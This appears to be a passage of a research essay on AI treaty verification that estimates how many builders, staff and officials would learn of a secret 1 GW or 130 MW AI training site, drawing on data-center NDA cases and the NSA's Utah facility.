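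The reasons for this secrecy are mostly commercial. The chief executive of Applied Digital, the developer in Rapides Parish, told NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public that the company is publicly traded, so an unannounced campus is inside information. An NDA keeps local officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. Landowners also raise their prices once they know who is buying, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. Both reasons are much weaker after the land deal closes and the company announces the project, but a separate NDA may still stop the developer from naming the company that will use the buildings.

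A treaty would change officials' incentives both to talk and to stay silent. The officials in these cases had to deflect questions from residents and reporters, but apparently not from an inspectorate or foreign intelligence service. An official at a secret AI site might be able to get protection or a reward for answering such questions. But a government can imprison people who talk, while a developer can only sue or take its project elsewhere. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger, so 14 or 17 months is not a forecast of how long a state could keep a site secret.

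Companies are also giving up some of this secrecy because residents resent it. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, and Saxena reports that Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November. The pledges cover agreements with public officials, not the NDAs that electricians sign, and they don't always apply to a company's partners or contractors.

### How reporters identified the hidden owners

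The city of Piqua, Ohio, signed an NDA with J5 LLC, a Delaware company that planned a data center on 600 acres under the name "Project Klondike". Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* linked J5 to Meta through an annual filing in Nevada, which gave the address of a building at Meta's California headquarters and listed a former Meta lawyer as manager. The link could be made without anyone in Piqua breaking the NDA. Meta didn't respond to Hunterbrook, so the identification is an inference, but a strong one.

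Hunterbrook then looked up all 78 companies that listed another J5 signatory as an officer. Six had links to data centers, including J5 and four that reporters or officials had already confirmed as Meta's. The sixth, Hatchbo LLC, has agreed to rent 500 MW of power equipment, but nobody has confirmed who owns Hatchbo. Hunterbrook also found that J5's NDA was almost identical to one used by another shell company in Mount Orab, Ohio. In Arkansas, two shell companies that turned out to be working for Google had the same manager, according to Quartz (2026). Reusing people and paperwork saves a company time when it builds many sites, but it also lets a reporter who identifies one site find others.

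Wisconsin had made an incentive deal with an unnamed company for an $837 million data center in Beaver Dam. In April 2025, Bloomberg reporters who had seen the documents named the company as Meta, citing one person familiar with the matter. Insurance Journal's *Meta Plans Nearly $1 Billion Data Center Project in Wisconsin* (2025), which carried the story, does not indicate that person's job or motive, so the source could have been an official, a contractor or someone at Meta. Meta confirmed the project on November 12, as Bloomberg's *Meta Pledges $1 Billion to Build AI Data Center in Wisconsin* (2025) reported, almost two years after the NDA.

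In November 2024, three months before officials announced the plan, the city council created a special tax district to help pay for the project. The agenda and minutes didn't mention a data center, but the agreement did, so anyone who read it would have known what the city was planning.

The public may learn who owns a data center without learning its scale, or the reverse. After Meta confirmed that it owned the Wisconsin site, the projected power use remained secret. ENR's *Lawsuit Filed Over Power Use Records at $1B Wisconsin Data Center* reports that an environmental law group sued the state's utility regulator in December to get the figure. In Mason County, Kainz found records from the local power cooperative that described a new customer's "2.2 gigawatt data center load" while the customer's name was still secret.

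Pima County, Arizona, signed an NDA in 2023 promising to conceal Amazon's role in a data center called "Project Blue" for five years or until the project was finished, according to Arizona Luminaria (2025), which obtained the agreement through a records request. But in July 2025 the county administrator released a memo that named Amazon. NBC called it a leak, while county officials and Matt Heinz, a member of the county's governing board, told the Arizona Daily Star that the release was unintentional. Heinz told NBC that he hadn't known the NDA applied to him until a developer's spokesperson called to accuse him of breaking it.

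Satellite images have also given sites away, including the Amazon site that Epoch AI found in Mississippi.

These examples include only secrets that came out, so they can't show whether hidden owners usually stay hidden. The reporters in Ohio, Wisconsin and Arizona also had an easier task than a treaty inspector would. The public already knew that someone wanted to build a data center in a particular place, and the reporters only had to find out who.

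### The NSA's Utah Data Center

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's electronic intelligence service, has built at least one large data center under security rules without hiding its existence. About a year before construction began, the Army Corps of Engineers published a notice inviting companies to bid for the work, which is reproduced in HigherGov's *Utah Data Center* (2009). The notice called for a 65 MW data center with 100,000 square feet of raised floor for computers, 900,000 square feet of support and office space, a chiller plant and backup generators for the full load.

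NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) added the cost and described the mission in general terms as supporting the intelligence agencies' cybersecurity work. More than 200 people attended the ceremony. So the site's scale was public from the start, even if the details of its work were not. At 65 MW, the site is smaller than a single building at Abilene.

The workforce was large for that size. For *The NSA's New Spy Facilities are 7 Times Bigger Than the Pentagon*, Sternstein (2013) interviewed Harvey Davis, the official in charge of construction, and reported a workforce of about 6,500 contractors and 150 Army Corps staff. Davis's core team had ten people, and up to 200 employees and contractors would stay to run the site. The figures seem realistic, since the NSA expected a similar computing center in Maryland to involve about 6,000 workers.

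The Utah figure works out to 100 contractors per megawatt. If it is a cumulative headcount, as it may be, it should be compared with the estimated 15,000 to 30,000 different people at Abilene, or about 13 to 25 per megawatt of facility power. Utah's office and support space explains some of the difference, and small sites tend to need more people per megawatt. There is no sign that the NSA used fewer builders because of its security rules.

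The NSA controlled who could work on the project and what they could read. Every civil servant in Davis's directorate, which had about 1,000 members, held a security clearance, which requires a government background check. Many of the bidding documents were available only to cleared defense contractors. A 2026 notice published by FedOps for a new office complex at the NSA's Utah site requires all contractor and subcontractor workers to be US citizens, because only citizens can get the necessary clearances. The rules for the original data center may have been different. A citizenship rule at a 1 GW AI site would make it much harder to find the roughly 1,500 electricians needed at the peak, and ordinary builders already struggle to hire enough.

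Some of the contractors in Utah knew what equipment the data center needed but not what it was for. This would have limited what they could disclose about its purpose, but anyone could look up its scale in the Corps's notice.

Insiders did talk to the press, but about faults, like the electricians at Abilene. In October 2013 the Wall Street Journal reported ten electrical failures at the site in 13 months, based on project documents and interviews with current and former officials. The failures had destroyed equipment and delayed the site's opening by a year. Fox News carried the beginning of the story, in which one official compared them to "a flash of lightning inside a 2-foot box".

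The most important disclosure about the NSA's work came from Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered the agency's computer systems in Hawaii and had no reported role in building the Utah site. In 2013 he leaked documents about the agency's surveillance programs. Soon afterward, NSA officials confirmed to Sternstein that the Utah computers would store millions of Americans' phone records. Snowden had access to documents that a pipefitter or electrician would never have needed to see. His equivalent at an AI site might be an engineer who manages training jobs from another city.

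The city of Bluffdale, which sells water to the data center, refused to tell the Salt Lake Tribune how much the data center used. The city argued that the figure could help someone estimate the site's computing power. The state's records committee rejected that argument and voted 5–0 to make the city release the records, according to Data Center Dynamics.

The figures could have misled anyone who used them that way. The records showed that the NSA was making minimum payments of about $29,000 to $32,000 a month, and the city manager told the Tribune, in a story carried by KSL, that the agency was using less water than it paid for. At the rate of $2.05 per thousand gallons reported by Gizmodo, those payments would buy 450,000 to 500,000 gallons a day, while outside estimates of the site's peak use were more than a million gallons a day. The electrical failures may explain the gap, since computers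 that aren't running don't need cooling.

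## A worked count of who could tell what the site is

Many people may know how large a secret AI site is without knowing what it is for, as at the NSA's Utah site. Papers on verifying AI agreements rarely distinguish these two kinds of knowledge, and most give no figure for how many people build and run a site.

### What verification papers assume

Baker and colleagues recommend methods that rely on people because large groups find it hard to collude without someone revealing it. To show how large the groups are, they counted the names in the published contributor lists of three AI models. OpenAI's GPT-4 has 287 contributors, including 85 "core" contributors. Meta's Llama 3 has 529, including 222 core, and Google DeepMind's Gemini has 1,254, including 712 core.

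The companies define "contributor" differently, and OpenAI's list leaves out the Microsoft staff who ran its computers. Baker and colleagues add that the lists probably omit product staff, supplier staff and the people who build and maintain data centers. So their count covers the people who make a model but hardly anyone at the site where it is trained.

They also say a violation might involve fewer people, because a government could use only a small group that it has vetted and keeps under surveillance, and because AI could take over much of the engineering. Even then, they expect a project to need leaders and people to build and maintain its data centers.

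According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 MW and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the chillers look like those of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the whole site fits in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

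They treat whistleblowers as a complement to satellites and sales records, and note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. They give no headcounts, and they acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of satellite images.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled covert projects for its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a contributor to the scenario, summarizes this work. The two governments could trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips, and one of them might have hidden the other 1.5 percent. The post gives no figure for how many people would house and run them.

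Koopmanschap and Barten use a world total of 20.2 million AI chips, and 1.5 percent of that is about 300,000. They estimate that more than that might stay hidden, on the order of a million chips. Part of the difference may be that Plan A assumes both governments can use the chip makers' customer records.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier AI development number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and he lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. These papers give numbers for chips and model developers, but not for electricians, utility planners or repair technicians.

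### How many people take part

The headcounts in earlier sections can roughly fill that gap. The larger of the two example sites has 1 GW of facility power, or about 685 MW of IT power at Abilene's ratio, and takes two years to build. The smaller has 130 MW of IT power, enough for the 100,000 H100s that Scher and Thiergart use as an example. The count runs from the first request for power to the end of the second year of operation.

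The table starts with the larger site. Each cell gives low, middle and high values. The number of different people is the headcount multiplied by its turnover factor.

| People | Headcount | Turnover factor | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building trades | 1,930 / 5,150 / 6,350 | 1.8 / 2.5 / 3.3 | 3,470 / 12,880 / 20,960 |
| Supervisors, commissioning teams, and server and network installers | 570 / 850 / 1,150 | 1.2 / 1.5 / 2.0 | 680 / 1,280 / 2,300 |
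| Operating staff | 375 / 500 / 830 | 1.2 / 1.4 / 1.6 | 450 / 700 / 1,330 |
| Utilities, permit offices, designers and suppliers' order desks | 300 / 500 / 715 | 1.0 / 1.2 / 1.4 | 300 / 600 / 1,000 |
| AI developer's staff | 287 / 529 / 1,254 | 1.0 | 287 / 529 / 1,254 |
| Total | | | 5,200 / 16,000 / 26,800 |

The first two rows add up to a peak crew of 2,500, 6,000 or 7,500. The middle value is closer to the high one, which has better evidence. For the building trades, a turnover factor of 1.8 corresponds to an average stay of about six months at Abilene, and 3.3 is the ratio at Fairwater. The factors for operating staff assume that 10, 20 or 30 percent of them leave each year. The factors for supervisors and people offsite are guesses. The developer's staff need no turnover factor, because a contributor list already includes people who have left.

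The count leaves out truck drivers, caterers, neighbors, workers' families and the factory workers who make prefabricated parts. Some of these people would know a good deal about the site, so the true number could be higher than even the high total.

### How much each of them knows

Someone who helped build or run the site might know any of four things: that it is a large data center, what its total power or chip count is, that it is for training AI, or who operates it and what the computers are working on. Many people know more than one of these, so adding the totals for the four groups would count those people more than once.

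The next table gives the percentage of people in each row who would know each thing. These percentages are guesses based on what each job involves. They assume that nobody announces the site's purpose, unlike at Abilene, where everyone on the crew could have read about it in the news.

| People | Large data center | Figures for the whole site | AI training | Operator and workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
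| Building trades | 60 / 80 / 95 | 0 / 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 10 | 0 |
| Supervisors, commissioning teams and installers | 100 | 25 / 40 / 60 | 5 / 20 / 50 | 0 / 2 / 5 |
| Operating staff | 100 | 20 / 30 / 50 | 10 / 30 / 60 | 5 / 10 / 25 |
| Utilities, permit offices, designers and order desks | 50 / 75 / 100 | 50 / 70 / 80 | 5 / 15 / 30 | 1 / 3 / 5 |
| AI developer's staff | 25 / 50 / 100 | 10 / 20 / 30 | 25 / 50 / 100 | 25 / 50 / 100 |

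Concrete crews might take the building for a warehouse and leave before they see anything that shows otherwise, so the share for the building trades is below 100 percent. Electricians who stay to hang busways over the racks would know it is a data center. A supervisor may see the plans for only one building, so fewer supervisors than utility planners know figures for the whole site.

The shares for AI training depend mainly on how many people in each row see the back-end network or the jobs that run on it. The high value of 10 percent for the building trades allows for electricians who recognize the equipment from working on other AI sites.

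The developer's staff know what they are training, but some may not know where the computers are. The low value is based on the assumption that the project tells only a quarter of them the location.

As an example of the calculation, the middle case has 5,150 people in the building trades at the peak. Multiplying by 2.5 for turnover and by 80 percent gives 10,300 who know that they worked on a large data center. Adding up the rows gives these totals for the 1 GW site:

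| What people know | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a large data center | 3,400 | 13,000 | 26,000 |
| Figures for the whole site | 440 | 1,400 | 3,800 |
| It is for AI training | 170 | 1,100 | 5,600 |
| The operator and the workload | 100 | 380 | 1,800 |

The low and high columns set every input to its extreme at once, which is unlikely, so the true numbers are probably closer to the middle.

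In the middle case, the AI developer's staff are 3 percent of everyone involved but 70 percent of those who know the operator and the workload. The contributor lists that Baker and colleagues used therefore cover most of the people who know the most, though they omit nearly all the participants.

The estimate for AI training is the least certain, with a high value 33 times the low one. It depends heavily on what ordinary workers can infer from equipment they only wire or cool, which nobody seems to have asked them.

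### Why a smaller site doesn't need proportionally fewer people

Crew size seems to depend on the number of buildings as well as on their power. The headcounts below for the smaller site therefore use a total crew of 900, 1,500 or 2,250, based on Abilene's range per unfinished building and JLARC's figure for one building. The smaller site has 19 percent of the larger one's IT power, so scaling labor by power alone would give a peak crew of about 1,140 in the middle case.

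| People at the 130 MW site | Low | Middle | High | Middle if proportional to power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building trades | 750 | 1,250 | 1,850 | 980 |
| Supervisors, commissioning teams and installers | 150 | 250 | 400 | 160 |
| Operating staff | 100 | 150 | 200 | 95 |
| Utilities, permit offices, designers and order desks | 150 | 250 | 400 | 95 |
| AI developer's staff | 287 | 529 | 1,254 | 100 |

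Some tasks, such as guarding a gate or watching a control room, need about the same number of people at a site of any size. The utility still needs a planner, a lawyer and a substation designer. A one-building site also has to bring in every trade for a single job.

The developer's staff may not shrink at all, because people still have to prepare the data, write the software and test the model when it is trained on fewer chips. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, which it trained on 16,384 H100s, about a sixth as many chips as the smaller site has. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, which was probably trained on 25,000 chips of an older type, according to Epoch AI.

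Even these headcounts could be too low. The Utah Data Center had about 6,500 contractors for 65 MW, while the middle case here has 3,500 different people building a site with twice as much power. However, Utah also had a lot of office space.

With the same turnover factors and shares as before, the smaller site gives these results:

| What people know | Low | Middle | High | Middle, as a share of the 1 GW site |
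|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a large data center | 1,300 | 3,600 | 8,700 | 28% |
| Figures for the whole site | 170 | 560 | 1,600 | 41% |
| It is for AI training | 100 | 510 | 2,600 | 47% |
| The operator and the workload | 80 | 300 | 1,400 | 80% |

Koopmanschap and Barten are right that a smaller site employs fewer people, but most of the reduction is among those who know least. A site with about 80 percent less power employs over 9,000 fewer people who know there is a large data center, but only about 80 fewer who know what it is for and who runs it. The count of 560 people who see figures for the whole site is probably too low, because an electrician at a one-building site can walk around it and count every generator.

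### Which assumptions matter most

Each row of the table below changes one part of the 1 GW middle case. Where a cell has two values, they are the results for that row's two alternatives.

| Change | Large data center | AI training | Operator and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 13,000 | 1,100 | 380 |
| Turnover factor of 1.8 or 3.3 in the building trades | 10,000 / 16,000 | 1,000 / 1,200 | 380 |
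| Chips go into an existing data center | 4,800 | 870 | 380 |
| A third of the trades' work moves to factories | 10,000 | 990 | 380 |
| Five 130 MW sites with separate crews | 17,000 | 1,500 | 450 |
| Five 130 MW sites with one cleared crew | 7,600 | 1,100 | 430 |
| 10 percent of the building trades recognize AI training | 13,000 | 2,100 | 380 |
| Developer's staff of 287 or 1,254 | 13,000 | 960 / 1,400 | 260 / 740 |

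Turnover changes the number of people who know the site is a large data center by about a quarter in either direction. It has little effect on the other two columns, because the workers who come and go most see the least of the computers.

Reusing an existing data center has the largest effect on that first number. Meta did something like this openly with its Blackwell cluster. In the table, reuse removes 80 percent of the work for the building trades, which is a guess. The original builders still know the data center exists, but they may not know its use has changed. Starting with an empty shell makes much less difference because it mainly removes the need for concrete and steel crews, who are the least likely to know what the building is for.

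Abilene's headcounts already reflect a lot of prefabrication, so the table assumes that only a third of the remaining work could move. It also adds about 1,500 factory workers and assumes that half of them learn their products are going to a large data center. If none of them did, the number would fall to about 9,600.

Together, five 130 MW sites have roughly the same IT power as the 1 GW site. Splitting the project this way takes more people, because each site needs its own guards, technicians and utility staff. The number who see figures for a whole site rises from 1,400 to 2,400, but most of them see only a fifth of the project. An inspector who found one site might therefore underestimate the rest. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs to remain useful when a project uses many small clusters, partly because very decentralized projects would involve many accomplices.

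If the same cleared crew builds all five sites in turn, the total falls by more than half compared with separate crews. This is based on the table's assumptions that a fifth of the crew is new at each later site and that each site has its own operating staff and local utility. At Abilene's 16 months per building, the work would take nearly seven years. Each crew member would also know about several sites, so one person could reveal more.

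These changes to construction barely affect how many people know the operator and the workload. That number depends on the size of the AI developer's team, which automation could shrink. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. If the team shrank to 50 people, the middle value would fall from 380 people to about 140, half of them operating staff. The technicians and managers at the site would then matter more to inspectors than the researchers would.

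### Thousands of participants, but few with decisive knowledge

Epoch AI stresses how hard it would be to vet thousands of workers from several organizations. For that reason, and because the cooling equipment is so visible, it thinks the common comparison with the Manhattan Project is somewhat misleading. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists a similar point among the common objections to a secret project: the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know about it.

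The count supports this view that secrecy is fragile, provided that an agreement requires all large data centers to be declared. A pipefitter could then make a useful report without knowing anything about AI, because the existence of a large data center that isn't on the list would be reason enough to send inspectors. Even in the low case, 3,400 people could make such a report about a 1 GW site. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which members can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in a member country. The country has no right to refuse, although no member has yet requested such an inspection.

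Incentives could also make more of these people willing to talk. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It concludes that programs work better if they pay rewards, protect people, accept anonymous reports, advise people who are deciding whether to report, and have enough staff and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to people who would be informing on their own government, and to their families.

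But everyone in Beri and Baker's sample came forward, so the cases can't show how many people with the same knowledge stayed silent. A reward is also worth less to someone who can't safely leave the country to collect it.

The opposing view is that few participants know anything decisive, and that a state can vet or isolate those few. In the middle case, only 380 of 16,000 people (2.4 percent) know the operator and the workload. Security services routinely clear groups of that size, and the NSA directorate responsible for the Utah site had about 1,000 cleared civil servants. One of the violators Scher considers is a covert state project whose staff are very good at security.

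The other 15,600 people may see nothing worth reporting. An electrician might not be able to tell a secret training site from any other government data center, and if the country has declared the site as a cloud facility, what the electrician reports would match the declaration. Exposure would then depend almost entirely on the 1,100 people who can tell that the site is for AI training, or on as few as 170 in the low case.

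Large numbers of people can also know where a site is without the location reaching the press. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that a Chinese AI company has started up a 1 GW site, but its source didn't disclose the location. Thousands of people presumably built the site. This is only weak evidence that a state can keep such a site secret, because its existence is public and foreign intelligence services may well know where it is.

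Both views can be right about the same site, since one is about hiding the building and the other about hiding its use. The headcounts also don't translate directly into a chance of exposure, because workers who share an employer, a dormitory and a fear of prison don't decide independently whether to talk. 13,000 such workers may be much less of a threat to secrecy than 13,000 people who decide independently.

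The few hundred people with decisive knowledge are the easiest for a state to vet, but isolating them could attract attention because they are also among the easiest for other states to watch. Most of them would come from the profession that Scher estimates at thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide, many of them known by name from papers and contributor lists. He suggests that intelligence agencies monitor such researchers and look for unusual hiring in financial records.
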